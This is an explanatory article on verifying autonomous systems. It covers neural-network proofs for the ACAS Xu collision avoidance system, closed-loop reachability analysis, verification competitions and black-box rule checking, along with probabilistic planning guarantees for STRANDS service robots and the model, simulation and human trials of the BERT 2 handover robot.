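The violation after "weak left" was a real fault. The solver found an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation. The researchers planned to retrain the network, which would change its weights and invalidate the earlier proofs for that network, so the engineers would have to verify it again.

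The researchers, however, judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers may well be right, since an unnecessary turn is usually less dangerous than a missed one, but they changed their minds about the requirement after seeing the result. As with the rewritten head-on rule for the BDI agent, a regulator would have to approve the change.

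Katz and colleagues also checked, for five arbitrary encounters, whether any input error up to a given size could change the advice. In one encounter, the advice stayed the same for all errors of up to 0.025 in each input, but not for all errors of up to 0.05. Engineers who know how accurate the sensors are can use such a result to tell whether sensor error could matter at that point. The result doesn't cover other encounters, and the researchers could prove a version covering all inputs only for small networks.

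### From good advice to aircraft that stay apart

In the head-on property above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. Even an aircraft that began a strong turn instantly would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network will not report a clear path, but by then its advice can hardly prevent a collision. Safety depends on whether the system raised the alarm much earlier and whether its successive advice kept the aircraft apart, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

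Closed-loop analysis covers the aircraft's motion as well as the network's advice. The analyst starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and computes a set that contains all the advice the network could give in those states. The analyst then moves all the aircraft states forward by one time step and repeats the calculation. If the resulting sets of states never touch the danger zone, no run from those starting states can enter it.

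*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual exercise in which research groups try their tools on such problems. One is VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks with 100 units each. Every second, a network gives its advice, the pilot accelerates up or down within a permitted range, and standard equations of motion give the new height. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending, 25 seconds before the two overlap horizontally. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

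The researchers ran a tool called CORA with four starting rates of descent. When the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved the requirement for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the least helpful permitted response, it proved the requirement only for the slowest descent. Each answer took less than a quarter of a second.

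The aircraft in these violations are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so these are not near-collisions. At the two fastest descents, the network also could not have prevented the violations. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. Even at that acceleration, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second would lose 20.1 feet in the first second and 9.4 in the next, leaving a gap of 99.5 feet. The case at 22.5 feet per second is more informative, because the same networks and starting positions are safe with the middle response and unsafe with the least helpful one. The guarantee therefore depends on how the pilot reacts, which no property of the networks alone could have shown.

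The analysis makes its own assumptions, including that the intruder flies straight and level and that the sensors measure correctly. It also becomes harder over longer periods, because each computed set is slightly larger than the true one and the excess can build up. In a 40-second spacecraft docking problem, CORA's sets grew so large that it could not determine whether the property held, although the simulated runs looked stable.

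### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round after each operation. Rounding can make the solver report a proof that does not exist, or make the network on the aircraft behave differently from the one in the proof. Reluplex also rounded, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the result but does not guarantee that it is correct.

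The problem has also affected the annual competition for neural network verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Excluding one tool that does not claim to give real proofs, they counted 7 wrong or unsupported answers with no tolerance and 58 with the tolerance. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had none under either rule.

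For the 2026 competition, the organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the reference software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the new rule a compromise because the reference software also rounds numbers. A more thorough solution would be for each tool to write out its proof so that a simpler, independent program could check it. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the competition's organisers still described it as a longer-term goal in 2025. Such proofs have become more useful now that AI can write verification tools. An AI coding agent, directed by two researchers over two months, wrote the tool that came second in 2026.

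A regulator who receives such a proof should therefore ask which arithmetic it covers and whether a second tool gives the same result. Properties that hold by a wide margin are safer to rely on than those that barely hold.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (the weights and similar numbers set during training) to 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks are now among the small ones. In 2017 their properties took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of these checks. The leading tools still combine bounds with splitting, as in the two-unit example, but they use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

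The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in large language models, and a tool may run out of time on any query. Tests on six image-recognition networks that researchers had trained specifically to be easier to verify give a better idea of the limits. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries and failed to finish about 5% of them. For one of the networks, the share was 14%.

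A network's size matters less than what the property covers. An ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of encounters, such as every intruder at a certain distance and angle, while a typical property of an image network covers only small changes to one photograph. It states that the network will still give the right label if every pixel changes by a tiny amount, for instance 2/255 of the brightness scale. One of the six networks labelled 84% of its test images correctly, and the tool could prove this stability for 66%. Such proofs don't show that a network recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a formula that describes every image of a pedestrian. For a driverless car's camera, a regulator can get proofs about small disturbances but will need test results for recognition.

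### When the regulator cannot open the network

All these methods need the weights, and a manufacturer may refuse to share them. Sakano, An and colleagues (2026), in *ROVER*, propose a method for a regulator who can only watch the robot operate. The regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities and time limits. One of their rules allows a car to leave the track if it returns within 60 time steps:

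G(*off track* → F[0,60] *on track*)

A program checks each recorded run against each rule and computes the margin by which the run kept or broke it. If the speed limit is 90 and the car's top speed was 84, the margin is +6; if the top speed was 102, the margin is −12. The regulator looks at how many runs passed, the average margin and the worst violation, and tells the designers which behaviour to improve. The designers retrain the robot, and the regulator tests it again.

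The researchers tried this on a car in the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. They recorded 100 runs of the car before retraining and evaluated both systems again afterwards.

| Rule | Runs that passed, before | After | Worst margin, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Car: return to the track in time | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
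| Car: do not accelerate during a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: do not linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

Retraining raised the pass rate under every rule, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 43.8, apparently because it counts a gain of 53 points for the robot's sharp turns, where its table shows 27. On three of the six rules, the worst violation was as bad after retraining as before. The method is useful here because, with a pass rate of 99%, readers could easily miss the one run in which the car left the track and did as badly as it had before retraining.

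It is less clear that the regulator's feedback caused the improvement. Sakano and colleagues describe the original robot as under-trained, and the designers gave it a few hundred more practice runs and new rewards. The paper reports no comparison with a robot that had the extra practice but the old rewards. The researchers also ran both versions on a real TurtleBot3 and observed a smoother path after retraining. However, they do not say how many runs they did, and the real robot turned more often than the simulated one.

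ROVER's rules are as precise as those in a proof, but its evidence comes from test runs. The authors state that they do not address rare events or how well the runs cover the possible situations. All the car's runs took place on one track with no other traffic. If the runs are independent, 99 passes out of 100 give 95% confidence that the car breaks the track rule in fewer than about 4.7% of runs under those conditions. By the 3/p rule, showing a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the count would start again after each retraining.

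## Service robots that run for months: the probability of finishing a task

The proofs about collision avoidance cover a single piece of advice or a few seconds of flight. A service robot in a care home or an office has to complete errands all day, for weeks or months, in a building where people close doors, move chairs and stand in the way. Nobody can prove that it will always complete them. Its makers can instead state a minimum probability p that the robot will complete a task if it starts now, provided that its map and its figures for the building are accurate.

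### Four deployments in a care home and an office

STRANDS, an EU research project, ran robots of this kind outside the laboratory. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes the project's first four deployments. In a large care home in Vienna, a robot guided visitors, accompanied walking therapy and showed the date, the menu and the news on its touch screen. In a security company's offices in Tewkesbury, England, a robot checked whether anyone had left a fire exit open and watched for unusual movements.

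The project counted a run as unbroken until the robot failed beyond recovery or an expert had to step in. The run continued if a nurse pushed the robot clear of a chair.

| | Care home 2014 | Office 2014 | Care home 2015 | Office 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Total running time | 20 days 19 h | 21 days | 27 days 8 h | 35 days 3 h |
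| Unbroken runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Longest unbroken run | 7 days 3 h | 6 days 19 h | 15 days 6 h | 28 days |
| Share of permitted hours spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

The last row matters because a robot that never left its charger could easily run for months.

Most failures in 2014 came from software that crashed or froze, which the team fixed. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. Of the seven runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two because of bugs in the project's own software, and four because of other hardware or software faults. Typical causes that year were USB drivers, power cables and the network. The planning model described below includes none of these failures, so its guarantees hold only if the robot is working.

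The robots also got stuck often. In the two 2015 deployments they made 2,288 recovery attempts, about 37 a day. An attempt counted as successful if no new failure followed within a minute or a metre. When a robot's bumper touched something, it asked people nearby for a push, and 177 of 325 attempts worked. When it found no clear path, it waited, reversed or asked for help, and 707 of 1,700 attempts worked. On carpet it tried driving harder, which worked 16 times out of 263. The long runs therefore depended a lot on repeated recovery attempts and on help from staff.

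Later deployments lasted up to four months, and *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees*, a summary by Oxford's GOALS Lab, puts the total at more than a year. However, a four-month deployment can contain many separate runs.

### Choices and chances

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, describe the planner that the project used in its later years. It treats the robot's work as a Markov decision process, a model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model has three parts:

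- a finite set of states, one of which is the start
- the actions available in each state
- for each state s and action a, the probability δ(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′

These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once an engineer fixes the policy, only the results of the robot's actions are uncertain, and a program can compute the probability of any outcome.

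Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, distinguish two uses of such a model. An engineer can verify that a property holds whatever the robot chooses, or have the program find a policy under which it holds. The STRANDS planner does the second, so the plan and its guarantee come out of the same calculation. If V(s) is the best achievable probability of success from state s, then V is 1 where the task is complete, and elsewhere

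V(s) = max over a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The program starts with V = 0 for every unfinished state and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

### The map, the logs and the task

Engineers draw the map by hand. Its nodes are useful places, such as either side of a door, and its edges are the routes between them. Each time the robot drives along an edge, it logs how long the trip took and whether it arrived. A statistical model then uses these logs to predict the travel time and the chance of arrival at a given time of day.

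Lacerda and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for one edge. At nine in the morning, the robot arrives with probability 0.7, ends up at a different node while avoiding people with probability 0.2, and gets stuck with probability 0.1. If the edge runs past the staff kitchen, the probability of getting stuck might rise to 0.4 at lunchtime.

The robot has to check whether a door is open before driving through it, so the state records whether the robot has found each door open, found it closed or not yet checked it. Each additional door can therefore triple the number of states.

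The user's task is a formula in temporal logic, restricted to tasks that a robot can complete in finite time. With U for "until" and ¬ for "not", the formula

(¬v0) U v1

means that the robot stays out of place v0 until it reaches place v1. A program turns the formula into a checklist of what is done and what remains, and then pairs every state of the building with every state of the checklist. One combined state might be "at v3, first room done, two rooms left". The planner looks for the policy most likely to reach a state in which the whole list is done.

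### What the planner puts first

The planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole task. Among policies that tie on this, it prefers the one that makes the most progress if the whole task becomes impossible. If policies still tie, it picks the one with the shortest expected time.

Progress is the amount by which the distance to completion shrinks. That distance is the smallest total difficulty along any route through the checklist. If the task mentions n yes-or-no facts, and k of their 2ⁿ possible combinations complete the next item, the difficulty of that item is log₂(2ⁿ/k). An item that needs one particular fact to be true, regardless of the others, has a difficulty of 1.

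The second aim came from experience with real robots. If a planner uses only the probability of complete success, it cannot rank actions once the robot finds one office locked, because that probability is then zero for every action. In the paper's comparison, such a planner stopped. With progress as the second aim, the robot carries on to the other offices.

Because the planner ranks its aims in a strict order, it would accept a ten-minute detour to raise the probability of success from 0.900 to 0.901. Lacerda and colleagues say that some slack between the aims would be easy to add, but they expect it to make little difference in their case. The user also can't specify that one room matters more than another. An alternative method that assigns a penalty to each skipped part of the task would allow this, but the researchers' version ran out of memory in a building with eight rooms.

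### Three rooms and a detour

The paper's main example is a simulated office with six rooms. The robot starts at node v3 and has to visit three of the rooms without entering node v0, where it might block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. Every movement is certain to succeed except the direct one from v3 to v4, which takes the robot to v4 with probability 0.8 and to v0 with probability 0.2.

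Complete success requires all three doors to be open, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. On the direct route, the robot would also need to avoid ending up in v0, which would lower its probability of success to 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.583. The planner therefore sends the robot on the longer route through node v10. The expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 seconds for runs that succeed and 14.58 seconds for runs that fail, since a robot that finds a door closed has less to do.

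The figure of 0.729 is the probability that the robot meets two different requirements, keeping the fire exit clear and visiting all three rooms. In this model, the robot on the detour has no chance of blocking the exit, so the remaining 0.271 is entirely the chance of finding at least one door closed. A fire officer cares about the exit, while the office manager cares about the rooms and might also want to know that the robot will visit 2.7 of the three on average. A supplier who quotes only the overall probability leaves out all of this information.

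### A delivery in Milton Keynes

The largest site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes with more than 2,000 square metres of floor. The robot, which carried a basket, had to go to the sender, wait for an object, take it to the receiver, bring it back if the receiver did not collect it, and then move away so that it didn't stand awkwardly beside someone. It had to wait at four doors for a person to hold the door open.

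The map had 94 nodes, and the model had 10,976 states, or 16,672 when combined with the checklist. Building the model, finding the policy and converting it into a form the robot could execute took less than 7 seconds, which is fast enough to plan each delivery on request, using predictions for that time of day.

The formula for this task counts three outcomes as completion: the receiver takes the object, the sender gets it back, or the sender never puts anything in the basket. The probability of completing the task can therefore be higher than the probability that the object is delivered. This definition suits scheduling, because the robot is free for its next job in all three cases, but a user who saw "95% success" would probably misread the figure. The robot also treats a press of the button on its screen as proof that the object is in the basket.

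### Predicted and observed success

Neither Hawes and colleagues nor Lacerda and colleagues compare the planner's predicted success rates with the rates the robots achieved. For the Milton Keynes deliveries, the paper gives no predicted probability or count of successes. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover the quality of the service. They did test another learned prediction, which path a walking person was about to follow, against data from a later week. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.29 with one week of training data to 0.53 with five.

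This is a serious gap, and it would be easy to close. If the planner predicts a 0.729 probability of success for each of 100 independent tasks, about 73 should succeed, and roughly 19 times out of 20 the number will lie between 64 and 82. A count of 55 would show that the model was too optimistic. The first four deployments completed 8,444 tasks, so a similar project could make this comparison separately for each kind of task and time of day. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes a similar check for a robot that hands objects to people, in which adding the gripper's measured failure rate lowered the model's figure from 90.0% to 88.2%.

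Field results from other robots at least indicate what a realistic prediction would be. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* (Schulze, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a transport robot for buildings with closed doors and lifts, tested in a care facility for older people and a university office building. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that this transport robot succeeded in 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 runs at the other. With so few runs, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94% at the first site and from 65% to 90% at the second. An earlier care robot, described in *Lio* (2020), succeeded in 85.5% of its daily deliveries between February and May 2020. The tasks differ, so the numbers don't show a trend, but a care home using either robot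 should have expected about one in every five to nine errands to fail.

Users may want a much higher probability of success than that. *QANAD* (2024) describes a hospital that demands a 99.9% probability of success for an urgent delivery of medicine. Its plan sends two robots with the same medicine along different routes, in case someone has closed a door. If each robot succeeded 88.6% of the time and their failures were independent, the probability that at least one delivered would be 98.7% with two robots and 99.85% with three, so the hospital would need four. But failures in one building are rarely independent. A broken lift, for example, could stop all four robots.

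Most other recent evidence comes from much shorter trials. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026), a real robot got through a doorway in all 15 attempts, and in 14 of 15 with a person in the way. Fifteen successes out of 15 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. *Habilis-β* (2026) measures the right thing, how often a robot needs human help during continuous work, but its runs typically last one hour. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports a 35.7% dialogue success rate for a library robot from a single scored conversation. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that long deployments log missed dockings, network failures and recovery times, because short trials rarely expose such problems.

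### When the figures go out of date

*Now or later?* (Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that a robot's plan can only be as good as its predictions. Suppose the office manager asks everyone to keep doors shut in winter, and each door is now open only 70% of the time. The probability of visiting all three rooms falls to 0.7³ = 0.343, less than half the predicted 0.729, but the planner will continue to report the old figure until the logs reflect the change.

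Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that the doors open and close independently. If the same person locks all three on leaving, the probability of success is 0.9. If no two doors are ever closed at once, it is 0.7. The true probability therefore lies between 0.7 and 0.9, as long as the rate of 0.9 for each door is right. In this example, a change in how often the doors are open does more harm than a wrong assumption about how they are related.

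The model can go wrong in other ways during a single task. Each plan uses one snapshot of the predictions, so a task that starts just before lunch may run into the lunchtime crowd. The basic model also assumes that a door stays as the robot found it. Lacerda and colleagues describe a variant that discards the record of a door being open once the robot has acted on it, which suits a busy building better.

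A runtime monitor can detect some of these changes. For example, it could raise an alarm if the robot finds a door closed in at least 11 of 50 checks. Assuming the checks are independent, the chance of a false alarm is less than 1% if the door is still open 90% of the time. If that rate has fallen to 70%, the chance of an alarm is 92%. A robot that checks the door five times a day needs ten days to collect 50 results, and during that time users may be relying on a figure that is twice as high as it should be.

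The robot's own behaviour also affects the data. The planner avoids edges where the robot has often failed, so the robot collects little new data about them and may keep avoiding a corridor long after somebody has removed the obstacle. After a software update, the robot has plenty of data, but they describe the old version.

### Planning with ranges

A planner can use a range for each probability instead of a single figure. If each door is open between 80% and 95% of the time, the probability of visiting all three rooms lies between 0.8³ and 0.95³, or about 0.51 and 0.86. The supplier can then guarantee only 0.51. This is lower than the 0.729 given by a single estimate of 90% per door, but it still holds if the doors are open only 80% of the time.

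The ranges can come from the robot's logs. If the robot has found a door open in 90 of 100 independent checks, the true rate lies between about 0.82 and 0.95 with 95% confidence. For a second door that was open in 10 of 10 checks, the range is 0.69 to 1. A planner that uses only the observed rates will choose the second door, at 1.0 against 0.9, but one that plans for the worst value in each range will choose the first, at 0.82 against 0.69, because the robot has checked it more often.

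*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) presents a related method for robots in dangerous places and demonstrates it with data from underwater vehicles. The method starts from a set of prior assumptions about the unknown probabilities, updates them with operational data, and checks the requirements before and during the mission. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists models with uncertain probabilities among the field's significant recent extensions, partly because so many models now come from data.

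Ranges of this kind account for having too few observations but not for changes in the rate. The winter rate of 0.7 lies outside the range from 0.8 to 0.95, so the guarantee of 0.51 no longer holds. Collecting more data can make this worse, since ten thousand checks from the summer would give a very narrow range around a value that is wrong for winter. Engineers can discard old logs, but this widens the ranges and weakens the guarantees.

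### Uncertainty without a probability

For some events, nobody has even a range of probabilities. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that doesn't know its exact position on a map of hexagonal cells. When it tries to move forward, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips into each of two other cells with probability 0.1. A successful move can end in either of two forward cells, depending on the robot's exact position. Yu and colleagues assign no probability to either one, and the planner assumes the worse.

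Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of finishing the task is 0.9 from one forward cell, 0.6 from the other, and 0.5 from each of the remaining cells. The value of moving forward is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.58. A planner that assumed, without evidence, that the two forward cells were equally likely would get 0.70.

Yu and colleagues gave a simulated robot the task of patrolling three areas forever without hitting an obstacle. On a map of 10 by 5 cells, the planner took around ten seconds to find a policy and guaranteed a success probability of 0.85. The policy succeeded in 868 of 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 steps each. This agrees with the guarantee, but the test was mild because the simulation settled the unknown outcomes at random, while the guarantee covers the worst case. The simulation also took every other probability from the planner's own model, so the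 runs check the calculation but give no information about a real building. The researchers did not use a physical robot.

The method seems well suited to modelling people, whose behaviour is often hard to quantify. But assuming the worst about everybody can leave very little to guarantee. If a person might block the corridor indefinitely, the robot's worst-case probability of getting through is zero.

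### A robot that checks its own limits

Somebody has to notice when the assumptions behind any of these guarantees fail. In regulation, self-certification normally means that a manufacturer declares its own product compliant. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues extended the term to a robot that assesses whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. They do not expect the robot to certify itself again, but if it finds that it has left those limits, or is about to, it should act to stop the problem getting worse.

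Such a robot has a self model that lists its parts and what each should be doing, for example that a sensor should report 20 times a second. It also has a safety model that contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case. Monitors compare the two models as the robot works, and a decision program like the BDI agent in the unmanned aircraft chooses the response.

The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that has to send its status to the ground at least once a second. According to its self model, the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the monitor infers that the aircraft can no longer send, and reports a violation. The agent then looks for a way to continue, and lands if there is none. The monitor's inference is not justified, because an antenna that counts as broken under this definition may only have lost the ability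 to receive. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in the next step, where the agent checks whether sending still works. The mistake is on the safe side, but it shows that the monitors need verification too.

The office robot's safety model could include the assumption that each door is open at least 80% of the time, with the 50-check rule used to monitor it. When the alarm sounds, the robot could recalculate its guarantee from recent data, tell its users the new figure, or stop offering the service. A regulator would have to approve these responses in advance, and the robot's owner would have to update the safety case.

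The proposal was a framework rather than a working system, and the first monitors were to be written by hand. According to the proposal, a sensor that reports wrong data at the right rate is harder to catch than one that slows down. For example, a laser scanner whose beam passes through a closed glass door would record the door as open every time, and the robot would calculate that it was well within its limits. The count of bumper contacts at that door would reveal the error, so each important assumption needs a check that doesn't depend on the same sensor.

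## A robot that hands parts to a person: proof, simulation and experiment compared

The papers on the STRANDS planner give predicted success rates but do not compare them with the robots' actual success rates. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* makes that comparison for one short task, in which a robot hands a table leg to a person. Matt Webster, who also led the unmanned aircraft studies, and six colleagues estimated the success rate with a model checker, a simulator and trials with ten volunteers. The estimates disagreed at first, so the researchers corrected the model and the simulator until all three methods gave 88%.

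### The handover

BERT 2 is a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a person assemble a table. When the person gives a signal, the robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot then checks three conditions:

- **Gaze:** motion-tracking cameras show the person's head turned towards the leg.
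- **Pressure:** the robot's fingers shift slightly, a sign that the person is taking the weight.
- **Location:** the cameras place the person's hand on the leg.

If all three hold within a time limit, the robot should let go. Otherwise it should keep hold of the leg and end the handover. The robot could drop the leg on somebody's foot if it lets go too early, and it wastes time if it doesn't let go.

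The researchers set a target success rate of at least 95% for a factory and at least 60% for a research prototype. They took seven further requirements from earlier research and from standards for industrial, collaborative and personal care robots.

### Three methods, three answers

The formal model was about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Like the office robot's planning model, it consisted of states and probabilities. It assumed that the person always looked, gripped and pulled correctly, and that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The 95% figure was a guess. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%.

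The figure was so high because the modelled robot could keep taking readings until it timed out at 100 seconds. If it reads all three sensors afresh each time, one round fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, and six consecutive rounds all fail about 8 times in a million. The modelled robot also never dropped the leg.

The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated body and a simulated person. In early runs the leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand, which the researchers had not considered. Their automatic check started only after the sensor readings had arrived, so they rewrote it to catch earlier drops. The handover then succeeded in 80 of 100 simulated runs. To find out whether the simulator or the formal model was closer to reality, they had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times with nobody taking it. It dropped the leg three times, so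 drops were less common than in the simulator, but the formal model had left them out.

Next, ten volunteers each did ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice. It failed to register the volunteer's pull seven times, when the pull was gentler than in other trials. It lost track of where the hand was three times, when the tracking system briefly lost the leg.

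### How the figures came to agree

The researchers used these trials to adjust the simulator. They replaced placeholder values for weights, materials and joint limits with realistic ones, and made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1, a value they chose by trial and error to bring the failure rate close to the observed one. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

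In one of the 500 runs, the control software crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time and the code did not handle that error. A fault with a rate of 1 in 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 100 trials, so the volunteers could easily have missed it. The simulator completed all 500 runs in under ten hours. The load on the simulating computer may have caused the crash, so it might never happen on the real robot, but the researchers cautiously kept it in their figures.

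They then corrected the formal model step by step:

| Change to the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (guessed sensor accuracy) | 99.9995% |
| Use the sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| Allow each sensor one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| Add grip failure, at 2% | 88.2% |
| Add the software crash, at 0.2% | 88.0% |

Better sensor figures made almost no difference as long as the robot could keep taking readings. The measured rates were per handover, for example 7 missed pulls in 98, but the model applied them to each reading, so a modelled sensor that missed a pull would probably register it a moment later. In reality, someone who pulls too gently is likely to be pulling just as gently a tenth of a second later, so the readings are not independent. Allowing only one reading per handover removed this error.

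### What the agreement is worth

Anyone can reproduce the model's final figure with a calculator:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The first three factors come from the trials with volunteers, which also gave the 88 successes in 100. The fourth comes from the simulator, which the researchers had tuned to the same trials. Once the model multiplied the right failure rates together, it was therefore bound to produce a figure close to 88%. The paper reports an average of 87.9% ± 0.1%, but that range only describes how closely the three figures match, not how precisely the robot's success rate is known.

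The match in the overall rate also overstates the tuned simulator's accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. The simulator missed pulls slightly less often than the real robot (6.5% against 7.1%) and missed hand locations more often (4.2% against 3.1%), so the two differences partly cancelled out.

If the 100 trials were independent, 88 successes would give a 95% interval of about 80% to 93% for the true success rate. But the trials came from only ten people, whose scores ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10. Treating each person as a single observation gives a rough interval of 78% to 98%. The robot clearly meets the 60% target. It probably misses the 95% target, although the second interval includes 95%.

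Both intervals apply only to people like the ten volunteers, eight of whom studied or worked in robotics. All ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers told them to try to complete every handover. The paper states these operating conditions, limiting its result to this "typical use case". A factory would need new trials with its own workers.

A better test of the model would be to predict data that the researchers had not used to build it. They could have fitted it to five volunteers and predicted the results for the other five, or changed the weight of the leg and predicted the new success rate before measuring it.

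The comparison was still useful, because each method exposed errors in another. The simulator showed that the leg could slip, tests on the real robot showed that it slipped too often in simulation, and the trials exposed the mistake about repeated readings. The researchers accept that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. If the methods still disagree after several rounds, they suggest claiming the lowest result, such as "at least 92%" when three methods give 92%, 98% and 93%. This is cautious only if each important kind of failure is covered by at least one of the three methods.

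*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar combination for a robotic arm that grasps debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements and checked them with software proofs and runtime monitors, in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults the engineers had planted. The tests also revealed requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation but ran into hardware limits. The workshop report lists larger and less narrowly defined tasks as an open problem for the BERT 2 method.

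### A safety rule that nobody tested

The researchers also checked the other seven requirements. For each one, the table gives the number of passes out of the runs that tested it, and the probability from the formal model.

| Requirement | Trials with people | Simulation | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, do not release | Never arose | 53 of 53 | 1 |
| If the person is ready, release | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.88 |
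| Reach a decision in time | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 1 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never arose | Not modelled |

Neither check of the rule against releasing the leg too early involved a person who was not ready, although the rule seems to have passed both. The simulation's monitor counted the person as ready only if the sensor readings indicated it. In all 500 runs, the simulated person was actually looking, gripping and pulling as instructed. The 53 "not ready" cases match the 32 missed pulls and 21 missed hand locations. In each case, the sensor readings were wrong, but the robot responded to them correctly by keeping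 hold of the leg.

The formal model has the same weakness. In it, the person always behaves correctly, and the sensors never report that someone is ready when they are not. The researchers set that error rate to zero because the trials had shown no such errors, but every volunteer was ready every time, so the trials could not have shown any. Nobody therefore knows how often BERT 2 would let go if someone touched the leg while looking elsewhere. By the formula for clean test records, the researchers would need 299 attempted handovers to unready people, with no releases, to support a rate below 1%. They could run these tests with a foam leg.

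The robot started too fast in 20 of 98 trials (20%) and in 63 of 500 simulation runs (13%). The paper's text gives the number of violations in the trials as 78, but its table shows that 78 is the number of passes. The rates differ, but nobody had tuned the simulator to reproduce this fault, so its appearance in both settings is better evidence than the matching success rates. The problem seemed to depend on the arm's position at reset, and the researchers recommended limiting the robot's speed then.

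The last rule in the table matters most for contact with people. Ninety passes out of 90 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.3%. The speeds and distances for this check came from the robot's own sensors, and the researchers say a real assessment should use independent ones.

### People who are distracted or tired

The BERT 2 model includes a probability that the person loses interest in the task, but the researchers set it to zero. If 5% of people gave up halfway (an invented figure), the success rate would fall from 88% to about 84%. The calculation is easy, but someone has to measure how often people actually give up.

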